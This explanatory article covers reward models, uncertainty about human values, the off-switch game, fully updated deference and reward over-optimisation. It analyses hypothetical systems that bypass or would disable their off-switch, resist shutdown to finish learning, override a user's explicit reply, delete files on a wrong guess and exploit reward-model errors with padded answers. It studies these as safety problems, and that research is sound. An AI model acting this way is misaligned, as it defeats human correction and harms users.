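# Computational budgets that force AI systems to discard uncertainty about human values

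## What does it mean for an AI system to be uncertain about human values?

An AI system that acts on people's behalf needs some description of what they want, and nobody can write a complete one. Developers therefore have the system learn it from evidence, such as people's choices, their corrections and their judgements about which of two answers is better. This evidence is always limited, and many different descriptions fit it about equally well. A system could represent this uncertainty by keeping several descriptions and assigning a probability to each, but most systems keep only one. This is partly because each additional description takes memory to store and time to consult. A single description is also simpler to build and train against, and it is easy to confuse this reason with the limits on computation.

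In this work, researchers represent human values, meaning what people want, as a mathematical function. A system is considered uncertain about those values when it assigns probability to more than one such function. A chatbot that writes "I'm not sure which you would prefer" may not assign any such probabilities.

### Reward functions and reward models

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or response a number for how much people value it. Nobody can observe this function directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats people's choices as noisy evidence about it. Developers of language models mostly collect those choices as comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This is often much easier than writing an ideal answer.

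A reward model is a neural network that developers train on such judgements to estimate the reward function. The usual design takes an existing language model and replaces its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small new layer that turns the network's internal representation of the text into a single score. Engineers call the large remaining part the backbone and the new layer the head.

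To connect scores with choices, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r1 and r2 are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers the first is

p = 1/(1 + exp(-(r1 - r2)))

Suppose the first response scores 2 and the second scores 1. The gap is 1, so the probability that a person chooses the first response is about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. In training, developers know which responses people chose but not the scores, so they adjust the network's weights to make those choices as probable as possible. They do this by lowering the average penalty, which is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the first response and 1.31 if the person chose the second.

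The predictions depend only on the gap between two scores. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1. A single score therefore has no meaning on its own, and a high score doesn't show that the evidence behind it is strong.

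### Three ways to reduce a posterior to one reward function

The posterior is the set of probabilities of the possible reward functions after the evidence is taken into account. Bayes' rule calculates it by multiplying each function's prior probability (its probability before the evidence) by how probable that function makes the evidence, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applied this to working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Earlier work had looked for a single function. The paper argued that behaviour typically carries too little information to identify one, and gave a four-state example in which at least three reward functions, each with its high value in a different place, explain the same actions.

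Suppose an assistant has to settle on one of three hypotheses about how much more a user values a detailed answer than a brief one. Most earlier users wanted brevity, but this user compares one pair of answers and picks the detailed one.

| Hypothesis | Extra reward for detail | Prior probability | Probability of the user's choice | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers detail | +3 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
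| Mildly prefers detail | +1 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Prefers brevity | -1 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Maximum likelihood ignores the prior and picks the hypothesis that makes the observed choice most probable, which is +3. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the most probable hypothesis under the posterior, which is -1. The posterior mean weights each value by its posterior probability and comes to about +0.57, which matches none of the hypotheses. An assistant using the MAP estimate would write briefly, while one using either of the others would write at length.

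Each of the three results is a point estimate, meaning one reward function kept as the best guess, with no record of how sure the system is. None of them includes the 44% chance that the user wants brevity. Discarding this uncertainty also makes predictions worse. Averaging the predictions of the three hypotheses gives a 58% chance that the user will choose detail again, whereas putting the mean of +0.57 into the Bradley–Terry formula gives 64%.

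Language-model developers normally fit reward models by maximum likelihood. A common variant adds a penalty on large weights. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, explains that for a linear head this penalty corresponds to a bell-shaped Bayesian prior centred on zero, which makes the fitted weights the MAP estimate. With a flat prior, maximum likelihood and MAP coincide.

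Researchers have disagreed about whether to use the posterior mean or the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the posterior's highest peak. Ramachandran and Amir favoured the mean, which minimises the expected squared error. They warned that the posterior typically has several peaks, so the highest one may represent the rest badly. Four years later, Choi and Kim argued for the MAP estimate in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because the mean averages in many reward functions that contradict the observed behaviour. In their example, a chain of five states has a small reward (0.1) at the left end and a large one (1) at the right, and an expert always heads right. Although the prior was centred on the true values, an agent that starts at the left end and follows the best plan under the posterior mean stays there and collects the small reward. The best plan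 under the MAP estimate matches the expert's.

The two sides use different criteria. The posterior mean does best on average over all the reward functions the posterior allows, and a single case where it does badly does not disprove that. Choi and Kim want a reward function whose best plan reproduces what the expert did, and an average of conflicting reward functions can fail to do this.

### Too little evidence, or people who disagree

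A reward model may predict a 50:50 choice for two unrelated reasons. It may lack data about responses of this kind, which is epistemic uncertainty and could be reduced with more evidence. Or the human judgements themselves may be split, because people disagree with each other or judge inconsistently, which is called preference noise.

The law of total variance, which *RewardUQ* applies to comparisons, separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Under this law, the total variance of the predicted choice equals the variance between hypotheses plus the average variance within each hypothesis. Suppose a system has two equally probable hypotheses, that everybody prefers the first response and that everybody prefers the second. It gives each response a 50% chance of being chosen. The total variance is 0.25, all of it between the hypotheses, and one more comparison would show which hypothesis is true.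 A system that is certain that half of all people prefer each response makes the same prediction with the same total variance, but all of that variance lies within its one hypothesis. Ten thousand more comparisons would not reduce it, so only the first system has a reason to collect more evidence.

Annotators often have real disagreements about which response is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels in two datasets where several people had compared each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed on about 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Errors in the responses contributed to some disagreements, but more than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or a prompt with two sensible readings.

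Developers usually reduce the labels for each pair of responses to a majority vote, which hides disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every annotator's label separately, and found that both kinds clearly favored one response even when annotators were divided. One of their models, trained on aggregated ratings on a five-point scale, scored the two responses further apart when annotators diverged than when most called a tie. The average gap was 1.22 points for divided pairs and 0.86 for ties, compared with 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner.

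A reward model trained on aggregated preferences can tell full agreement from an even split if developers keep the proportion of votes on each side as the training label, although *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) claims that it cannot. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry model can then register a split only by shrinking the gap between the two responses' scores. A gap near zero could mean that everyone finds the responses about equally good, or that half the annotators love one and half love the other.

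A natural remedy is to have the model output two numbers per response, an average reward and a spread, but comparisons alone cannot determine both. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying every average and every spread by the same constant leaves all predicted choices unchanged, so the size of the spread is arbitrary. They add a second kind of label, which records whether each response clears a low and a high quality threshold, and prove that two thresholds are enough to determine both numbers. Even then, the spread measures preference noise, so it can be wide when data is plentiful or narrow when there is almost none. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore measures lack of evidence by the disagreement among several networks trained on the same task, and preference noise by the spread of several annotators' ratings.

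Whether uncertainty counts as preference noise or epistemic uncertainty also depends on whose preferences the system is trying to estimate. Liu and colleagues list an average over everyone, a subgroup and a single individual as possible targets. If half of all users like long answers, that split is fixed preference noise for a system that serves the average user. An assistant that serves one person instead has epistemic uncertainty about which half that person belongs to, which it could resolve by asking.

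### How reward estimates enter training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first teach a language model to follow instructions by having it imitate good example answers. They then collect human comparisons between its responses and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits how far the process can exploit errors in the scores. The result is a policy, which here means the probability that the model produces each possible response. Lambert places RLHF among three main methods for turning a raw language model into a useful one, alongside imitation of examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

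Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In the last step of RLHF, the best policy under the drift penalty changes each response's probability, relative to the starting model, according to its reward, so one can calculate the reward from that change. Up to a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt, the reward equals β log(new probability / old probability), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of one response while halving that of another, the implied difference in reward is log 4, or about 1.39, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 80% chance that a person prefers the first. Liu and colleagues describe DPO as maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model. DPO also produces a single estimate of the reward, which is now implicit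 in the policy.

### Four places where uncertainty can disappear

An AI system can first discard uncertainty about human values when its reward model is fitted. Maximum likelihood returns one set of weights and keeps no record of the other sets that would have explained the comparisons almost as well. There are bound to be many of these, since the model must be able to score any text and even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgements. *RewardUQ* identifies it as standard practice for reward models to predict a single number without accounting for the epistemic uncertainty that comes from a finite dataset.

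A developer who keeps several fitted models can still lose information about uncertainty when scoring responses. Suppose the models score one response between 1.9 and 2.1, with an average of 2.0, and another between 0.7 and 3.7, with an average of 2.2. If the developer passes on only the averages, the second response ranks higher and there is no sign of how uncertain its score is. *RewardUQ* compares reward models that output a range as well as a score, and it counts a predicted preference as confident only if the two responses' ranges do not overlap.

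An AI system can also collapse its posterior over rewards to a single estimate during planning, when it uses what it has learned about rewards to choose actions. This is sometimes harmless. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the plan that is best for the posterior mean reward also minimises the expected loss over the whole posterior. This holds because a fixed plan's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so averaging the rewards first gives the same answer as averaging the values afterwards. The proof compares only plans that ignore later evidence about the reward, so it does not cover a system that can ask a question and then change course.

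Training the final policy can remove whatever uncertainty remains. Once training ends, the language model normally answers users without the reward model, so uncertainty recorded in the reward model affects those answers only if training has already turned it into behaviour such as caution or asking questions. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) argues that RLHF discourages such behaviour because its objective favours highly rated single responses over hedging or asking what the user meant. This problem comes from the choice of objective, so a larger computing budget alone would not fix it.

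Laidlaw and colleagues pursue a formal alternative called the assistance game, in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and share a goal that only the person knows at the start. The idea dates to work from 2014 and 2016, where it appeared under the names "hidden-goal MDPs" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The machine is rewarded for meeting the real goal, not for pleasing a judge, so it benefits from watching the person, asking questions and staying uncertain about what it cannot yet infer. In their Minecraft version, an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. At one point it builds the walls too high, the player breaks a single block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the rest of the extra row. Researchers had largely dismissed such games for complex settings, partly because planning with an uncertain reward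 takes so much computation.

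## When does a single estimate of values lead to a different decision?

Replacing a posterior with one reward function sometimes makes no difference to what an AI system does. As Ramachandran and Amir's proof implies, the posterior mean is enough if the system makes a single choice, cares only about expected reward and can learn nothing more before it acts. This is because expected reward is linear in the reward function. If the posterior gives probability p1 to reward function r1, p2 to r2 and so on, the expected reward of an action a is

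E[r(a)] = p1 × r1(a) + p2 × r2(a) + ...

The sum on the right is also the posterior mean reward of a, so the mean ranks every action in the same order as the full posterior. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) call this well known for Markov decision processes, planning problems where each action leads to each possible next situation with a fixed probability. They point out that this result no longer holds once the system can learn more about its reward function, for example from a person's decision to switch it off.

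Uncertainty also matters for a system that avoids risk. Suppose two hypotheses about human values are equally probable. One action is worth 5 under both, while another is worth 20 under one and -10 under the other. Both actions average 5, so a system that keeps only the posterior mean cannot tell which is riskier.

### Tidying a shared drive

Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy a shared drive full of old drafts. Based on earlier requests, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to the user wanting the drafts gone and 0.2 to the user still needing them. It can delete the drafts, archive them or leave them alone. It can also ask first, with a penalty of 1 for the interruption. If it asks and the user always answers correctly, the assistant deletes the drafts in the first case and leaves them alone in the second.

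| Action | User wants drafts gone (0.8) | User needs drafts (0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | -60 | -4 |
| Archive | +6 | -1 | 4.6 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then act | +9 | -1 | 7 |

An assistant that keeps only the MAP estimate assumes that the user wants the drafts deleted. It deletes them, expecting a reward of 10, but the true expected reward is -4, which is worse than doing nothing. An assistant that keeps only the posterior mean archives the drafts, for an expected reward of 4.6. An assistant that keeps the full posterior asks the user, for an expected reward of 7.

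An assistant that uses the posterior mean still avoids deletion, because the possible loss of 60 pulls the average for deletion below zero. But it has no reason to ask the user, because it treats the mean as the true reward function and so believes that archiving is best whatever the user replies. It calculates that asking yields 4.6 - 1 = 3.6, less than the 4.6 from archiving right away, so it skips the question. It would also skip the question with any other single reward function, since a system that believes it already knows the rewards expects to gain nothing from an answer about them.

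The gain from an answer is called the value of information:

value of information = E[max over a of E[r(a) | answer]] - max over a of E[r(a)]

The first term is the expected reward when the assistant hears the answer and then picks the best action, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the expected reward of the best action without an answer. In the example these are 8 and 4.6, so the answer is worth 3.4 and the assistant should ask as long as asking reduces the reward by less than that. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets out a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. It shows that the value of an answer is never negative for agents that maximise expected reward, are certain to update by Bayes' rule and can learn without losing reward.

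The value of asking can be zero even when the posterior is wide. Suppose the assistant is unsure whether deleting the drafts is worth 10 or 3 to the user, and no other action is worth more than 2 in either case. It would delete them whatever the answer. Only decision-relevant uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that could change which action is best, gives the assistant a reason to ask.

Even a highly confident assistant can have reason to ask when one of the possible mistakes is very harmful. If the probability that the user wants the drafts gone rises to 0.95, deleting them has an expected reward of 6.5 and archiving them 5.65. The MAP estimate and the posterior mean now both lead to deletion, but asking has an expected reward of 8.5. Asking remains the best option until the probability passes about 0.983. At 0.99, deleting yields 9.3 and asking 8.9, so an assistant with the full posterior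 also deletes the drafts without asking.

A system can also use its uncertainty badly. An assistant that ranked actions by their worst outcome would leave the drive untouched, because leaving it never scores below 0, while archiving and asking can both end at -1. The small penalty for asking would be enough to stop it from asking. Neth notes that some decision theories giving extra weight to bad outcomes recommend refusing even free information, because it might be misleading. Making a system cautious about risk therefore does not automatically make it willing to consult people.

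### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a system that a person may want to stop. Their game has a robot, a human and one possible action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U but cannot simply write it down. The robot wants to maximise the human's reward and has only a probability distribution for U. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
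- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, by proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Without deferring, the robot has to choose between acting and switching off on the basis of the average alone. The gain from deferring is

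gain = E[max(U, 0)] - max(E[U], 0)

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the first term is about 1.40 and the second is 1, so the gain is about 0.40. With a standard deviation of 1, the gain falls to about 0.08, and with no uncertainty it is 0. A robot that is certain U equals 1 has no reason to prefer deferring over acting, even if it is wrong about U.

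The gain also depends on how the robot interprets being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that treats the human as a random part of the environment, like lightning, and the switch as unrelated to U. Waiting then only adds a chance that something will interrupt a good action or permit a bad one, so this robot never strictly prefers to defer, however uncertain it is. A robot strictly prefers to defer only if it is unsure about the reward and treats the human's decision as evidence about it.

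A robot that is fairly confident gains little from deferring to a rational human, and a small rate of human error can cancel this gain. Neth shows this with an example adapted from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant decides whether to book a hotel. The assistant believes the booking's value to its user is equally likely to be anywhere between -10 and 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Proposing it first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because the user rejects the 10% of cases that are bad and the rest have an average value of 45. Booking without asking is better if the user's reply misrepresents their preference more than about 1.2% of the time.

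### Human error and the limits of deferral

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly clear idea of what it should do and the toddler does not, so handing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. For a robot whose belief about U is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive a formula for the trade-off:

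gain = σ² × s - |μ| × P(correction)

Here s is the average rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and P(correction) is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the benefit of corrections being related to the action's real value, and it grows with the variance of the robot's belief. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random.

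Suppose again that the mean is 1 and the standard deviation 2, and that the human judges U with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is also 2. The first term is about 0.53 and the second about 0.36, so the gain from deferring is 0.17, compared with 0.40 for a perfect judge. If the error's standard deviation doubles to 4, the gain becomes -0.06 and the robot does better by acting. A robot certain that U equals 1 would choose to act even when the error's standard deviation is 2. It expects the human to allow the action only 69% of the time, so it expects 0.69 from deferring and 1 from acting at once.

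These results assume a normal distribution for the robot's belief. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removes that assumption and allows any pattern of human error. In its analysis, the robot needs five numbers to decide whether to defer: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how often the human judges correctly in each case. Acting beats deferring when the expected gain from good actions that the human would wrongly stop exceeds the expected loss from bad actions that the human would rightly stop. A system can therefore make this decision without storing its whole posterior, but a single reward function does not contain the five numbers it needs.

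Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. In the hotel example, when 2% of replies are misleading, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while an assistant that listens to the reply and then decides for itself still expects 40. After hearing "no", this assistant calculates that the booking is worth about +2.8 on average, because it was so confident beforehand, and it books the hotel anyway. Good's theorem guarantees that free information cannot lower the assistant's expected reward, but it does not guarantee that the assistant will do what the person asks.

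This difference is small in the shared-drive example. Suppose the user gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. After subtracting the penalty for asking, an assistant that proposes deletion and obeys the reply has an expected value of 5. One that treats the reply as evidence has an expected value of 5.3, because when the user says "I need them", it archives the drafts in case the answer is mistaken. Archiving without asking has an expected value of 4.6. But archiving after that reply overrides what the user explicitly said, and whether this is acceptable depends on how well the assistant's probabilities match reality.

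Neth considers this a serious problem for the whole approach. The off-switch game is attractive because designers cannot specify the correct reward function, and a robot that defers does not need it. But if people sometimes send misleading signals, whether the robot defers depends on its prior. Neth expects a correct prior to be as hard to specify as the reward function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty makes it defer more but also makes it less useful. They simulated a designer who builds a robot for unknown customers, each of whom gives the robot a noisy indication of what they want. The average value to customers was highest when the spread of the robot's belief matched the correct posterior. A wider spread reduced the value because the robot paid less attention to the evidence about which action to propose, and the loss was larger when it had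 more actions to choose from. Too little uncertainty makes a robot hard to correct, so a system needs about the right amount.

### Learning from 30 noisy preferences

The original game doesn't specify how the robot forms its belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds that step. In this version, the human first sends a list of choices between pairs of options, and the robot uses a machine-learning method to estimate the human's reward function from these choices. The robot can then replace the status quo with a new option immediately, do nothing, or defer to the human.

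The running example is a robot that learns how much butter somebody likes in a risotto from statements such as "6.5 is better than 3.5". The robot starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that relate the amount of butter to how good the risotto tastes. Each comparison makes some curves less probable. Many different curves are still plausible after eight comparisons, and fewer after thirty. When two options are close in value, random noise can make the person choose the worse one.

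The central proposition compares a rational human with an error-prone one, and a robot that is certain about the human's rewards with one that is not.

| | Robot is certain | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human is rational | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human makes errors | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected reward is at least that of acting and of doing nothing |

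The bottom row matters most in practice because real people make errors. In that case, uncertainty is necessary for deferral but does not guarantee it. Benavoli and colleagues prove similar results for a human who cannot distinguish options that are close in value, and for a human with several competing reward functions.

In the paper's variant where each message lowers utility, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because it expects to learn nothing from the message. The assistant with a point estimate skips its question in the shared-drive example for the same reason.

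The paper then turns to the robot's own computing limits. Calculating the posterior is the most expensive step, so the authors compared four ways of doing it. In order of increasing cost for a small set of preferences, they were:

- the MAP estimate, which keeps one curve and no uncertainty, and which the authors treat as equivalent to fitting an ordinary neural network
- the Laplace approximation, which puts a bell-shaped distribution around the MAP estimate
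- expectation propagation, which also produces a bell-shaped distribution but chooses its centre and width to match the posterior's average and spread
- sampling from the exact posterior, which is lopsided and so has no bell-shaped form

They ran 1,000 simulations. In each one they drew a reward function at random, generated 30 noisy preferences from it and calculated the robot's best decision under each of the four methods. The robot with the MAP estimate never deferred. The other three methods produced similar proportions of acting, doing nothing and deferring, with sampling closest to the optimal decision. They conclude that using an approximate posterior is better than ignoring uncertainty entirely.

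The result for the MAP estimate followed from the proposition, which proves that a robot that is certain about human values never finds it optimal to defer to an error-prone human. The more informative finding is that the method that used the least compute while keeping any uncertainty led to nearly the same decisions as the method that used the most. In this setting, a limited computing budget would justify using a rough posterior but not a point estimate.

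However, the setting favoured the approximations, because there were only 30 preferences and the true reward functions came from the same family of curves that the robot assumed. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a shared, correct prior is unlikely in real applications. They also report how often the robot made each decision, but not how much reward it lost by deciding differently, including by never deferring.

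### Does a robot that never defers disable its off-switch?

Benavoli and colleagues interpret a robot that does not defer as one that disables its off-switch. They reason that the robot proposes a new option only when it expects an improvement, so if it does not defer, it will go ahead with the option. They conclude that AI systems built on models without a measure of uncertainty risk disabling their own off-switches.

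The game is not detailed enough to support this reading. A robot can avoid deferring by doing nothing, which leaves the switch as it was. Acting without asking also does not by itself prevent a person from intervening. The user can still close the program while the assistant is deleting the drafts. In the original off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define acting at once as bypassing human oversight, and mention disabling the switch as only one way to do so. Neither game includes disabling the switch as a separate move with its own consequences.

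The difference is clearest when sending the human a message carries a penalty. A robot that is certain about the rewards and faces a perfectly rational human declines to defer only because of that penalty. It believes this human would press the switch only when that was the right thing to do, so it would gain nothing by disabling the switch and would leave it alone if disabling it took any effort.

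An error-prone human does create an incentive to disable the switch. In the earlier example, a robot certain that U equalled 1 expected a reward of 0.69 if the human had the final say and 1 if not. If it could disable the switch and was free to do anything that raised expected reward, it would do so as long as the act of disabling it used up less than 0.31 of that reward. The proposition therefore supports the weaker but still important conclusion that a system with a point estimate expects no benefit from human intervention and may expect it to reduce reward. Whether the system would act on this depends on its abilities and what else its developers have trained it to do.

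### Fully updated deference

Critics of assistance games argue that a system has a reason to defer only while it has something to learn. This is known as the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay for general readers, traces it to a dispute between two AI safety groups, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised it against the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

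A system that defers to people because they know something about its goal that it does not could also learn this by watching them, asking them questions and studying what they have written. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn, its remaining uncertainty can no longer change its decisions. Because expected reward is linear in the reward function, the system then acts as if the posterior mean were its fixed reward function, and it has no more reason to accept correction than a system that had a fixed goal from the start. If it can foresee this, it may resist being switched off so that it can finish learning and then act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept part of this argument. The human's decision is the only source of information in their game, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

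Defenders can reply that it is harmless for a system to stop deferring if it has learned the right values. For example, a user who has just said that the drafts can be deleted does not want the assistant to ask again. They can add that learning takes time and effort, and that the system has an incentive to defer while it learns.

The critics are more worried about a system that ends up confident and wrong. The 2022 essay describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to ask people about their preferences, but no answer about colours would make it reconsider the paperclips. Similarly, under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the drafts in the shared drive belong to a colleague, and the assistant has no hypothesis in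 which that matters, it will not discover the problem by questioning the user.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that uncertainty about values guarantees lasting control, and defenders of the approach have to show that the system's hypotheses include something close to the truth. But it is not a reason to prefer a point estimate, because a system with a single reward function is in the "fully updated" position as soon as training ends, however little it has learned. Keeping a posterior at least delays that position until the evidence has had some effect.

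### Deference by rule

A system can also defer because its developers require it to. In September 2026, for example, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. The draft would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The second requirement addresses the concern that an AI system may go to dangerous lengths to complete a task. The 37-page document is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

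Benavoli and colleagues prove that uncertainty is necessary for deferral in a robot that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Their proof does not cover a model that follows a rule against resisting shutdown. Such a model could have a point estimate, believe that the person is making a mistake and still stop. The rule also avoids some weaknesses of the off-switch game, since it does not depend on the prior, the rate of human error or how much remains to be learned. It needs hardly any computation when the model is running.

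However, a rule about shutdown applies only once somebody tries to intervene. The assistant with the MAP estimate could delete the drafts in a few seconds, before anyone had time to object, and still comply fully with a duty never to resist correction. To prevent the loss, it would need a reason to pause before deleting them. Developers could provide one by adding another rule, such as always asking before deleting anything permanently, or by training a language model to ask clarifying questions.

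In the shared-drive example, such a rule raises the expected reward of the assistant with the MAP estimate from -4 to 7 when the probability that the user wants the drafts gone is 0.8. When the probability is 0.99, the rule lowers the expected reward by only 0.4, because the assistant asks first instead of deleting at once. For a known type of action with a large possible loss, a fixed rule can thus provide most of the benefit of the posterior with almost no computation.

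Developers have to anticipate each type of action that needs a rule. Permanent deletion is an obvious one, but the importance of many other choices, such as which meeting to move or which paragraph to cut, depends on the user. An assistant that had to ask before every such choice would be tiresome to use, so the rule would need some estimate of which choices are important. A posterior over the user's values provides that estimate by showing where the best action differs between plausible accounts of those values.

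## What happens when a system is optimised hard against one reward estimate?

A search for responses with a high estimated reward finds good responses, but also ones that the estimate overrates. The simplest such search is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score.

Suppose the true quality of responses is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The estimated rewards then have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so if the system chooses the highest-scoring of 100 responses, that response has an estimated reward of about 3.5. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that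 score on average, and the response's true quality is only about 1.8. With a perfect reward model, the chosen response would have a quality of about 2.5.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. With normal distributions centred on zero, a response with estimated reward s has an expected true quality of

s × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

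If the error's standard deviation doubles to 2, the best of 100 responses scores about 5.6 and has a true quality of about 1.1.

A system that used both variances would estimate the true quality at 1.8 instead of 3.5. It would still pick the same response, because halving every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged. The adjustment changes the choice only when the reward model is more accurate for some responses than for others. Suppose two responses both score 3, but the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first, a familiar kind of response, and 2 for the second. Their expected true qualities are 2.4 and 0.6. A system that keeps only the scores would rank them equally.

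These adjusted values are posterior means. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model of reward learning, a policy's expected true reward equals the average posterior mean of the responses it chooses. A system that searches for a high posterior mean therefore gets, on average, the reward it predicted. But this requires a correct prior over the quality of every possible response, which nobody has for text. The usual maximum-likelihood fit also doesn't make this adjustment.

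### Why the true reward can fall

Independent noise makes search less useful, but not harmful. With 10,000 responses in the first example, the top-scoring response's estimated reward rises to about 5.4 and its true quality to about 2.7. Gao and colleagues observed true reward falling, so they concluded that independent noise was not the only cause. They mostly attribute the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length stops helping.

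A rare flaw of this kind is enough to reverse the trend. Suppose one response in 1,000 is padded with impressive filler, and the reward model scores it 8 although its true quality is -3. All other responses are as before.

| Responses sampled | Average estimated reward of the chosen response | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | -1.1 |

Ten samples rarely include a padded response, but 1,000 samples include one 63% of the time, and it is then selected. This is an example of over-optimisation, in which the estimated reward keeps rising while the true reward levels off or falls.

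Training a policy on the estimate can do more damage than choosing among samples, because it changes which responses the model writes. As in the earlier account of DPO, the best policy under a drift penalty of strength β multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. In the example, padded responses start at 0.1% of the total and rise to 4% when β is 2, 52% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the true reward lost in this way. The estimate's error appears in the formula as exp(error/β), so the distortion grows exponentially as the error grows or the penalty weakens.

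Each training step also starts from the policy the previous step produced, so the model can drift far from the responses people originally compared. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that a reward model predicted preferences well for the kinds of response its training data covered and poorly for others. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) found that as the policy drifted during training, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, which is chance.

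An imperfect estimate does not always produce a rise and then a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all off by the same constant still ranks responses correctly, so more search does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour responses that the search can reach.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used those labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

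They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the responses that the new policy writes. It is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is log n - (n - 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples. If d is the square root of this divergence, two formulas fitted the change in gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(a - c × d)

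reinforcement learning: R = d(a - c × log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and c describes how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. Under the best-of-n formula, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2c) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

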